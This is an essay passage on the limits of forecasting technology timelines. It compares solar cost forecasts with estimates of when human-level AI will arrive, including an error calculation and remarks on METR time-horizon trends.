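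Farmer and Lafond did predict when one technology would cross a threshold, but they knew where the threshold was. They supposed that a rival to solar panels cost a third as much in 2013 and would stay at that price. With solar costs falling about 10% a year, the two would cost the same after 11 years, in 2024. If they had known only that the rival's price was between a third and a thirtieth of the price of solar, the date could have been anywhere from 2024 to 2047, even though the solar trend would have been just as reliable.

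Forecasters of human-level AI are in the second position. Suppose that the price trend gives a typical error of five years, and that a forecaster's estimate of the computing needed is typically wrong by a factor of 100. At a two-year doubling time, the second error is worth 13.3 years. If the two errors are independent, together they come to:

√(5² + 13.3²) = 14.2 years

Someone who knew future computing prices perfectly would reduce the error only from 14.2 years to 13.3. The software lag would add to both figures.

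Solar power shows that people can forecast a technology's price well but its effects poorly. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error estimate and warned that production seemed less likely than cost to follow a steady exponential. Solar power is still far short of that share, although panels have become very cheap. Quartz reported in 2021 that politics and opposition from established energy companies had slowed adoption even as costs fell faster than experts expected. People can at least track adoption from year to year, which they can't do for the amount of computing that human-level AI needs.

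*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a recent method that combines expert judgement with past trends. Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised, but not what the technology would cost. They then used data on older technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast its cost would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with actual costs. The method works because there are many older technologies to learn from, but there are no earlier human-level AIs from which to estimate how much computing such a system needs.

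Forecasts based on METR's time horizon are somewhat closer to the cases these studies tested, since they extrapolate a measure of ability itself. Farmer and Lafond's formula still gives a reason for caution, because the time-horizon record is only a few years long and a small error in the growth rate soon leads to a large error in the forecast.

None of this shows that expert judgement is better than trend extrapolation at predicting when a new ability will arrive. The 1964 RAND panel made roughly that kind of forecast, and only about one in six came true on time.
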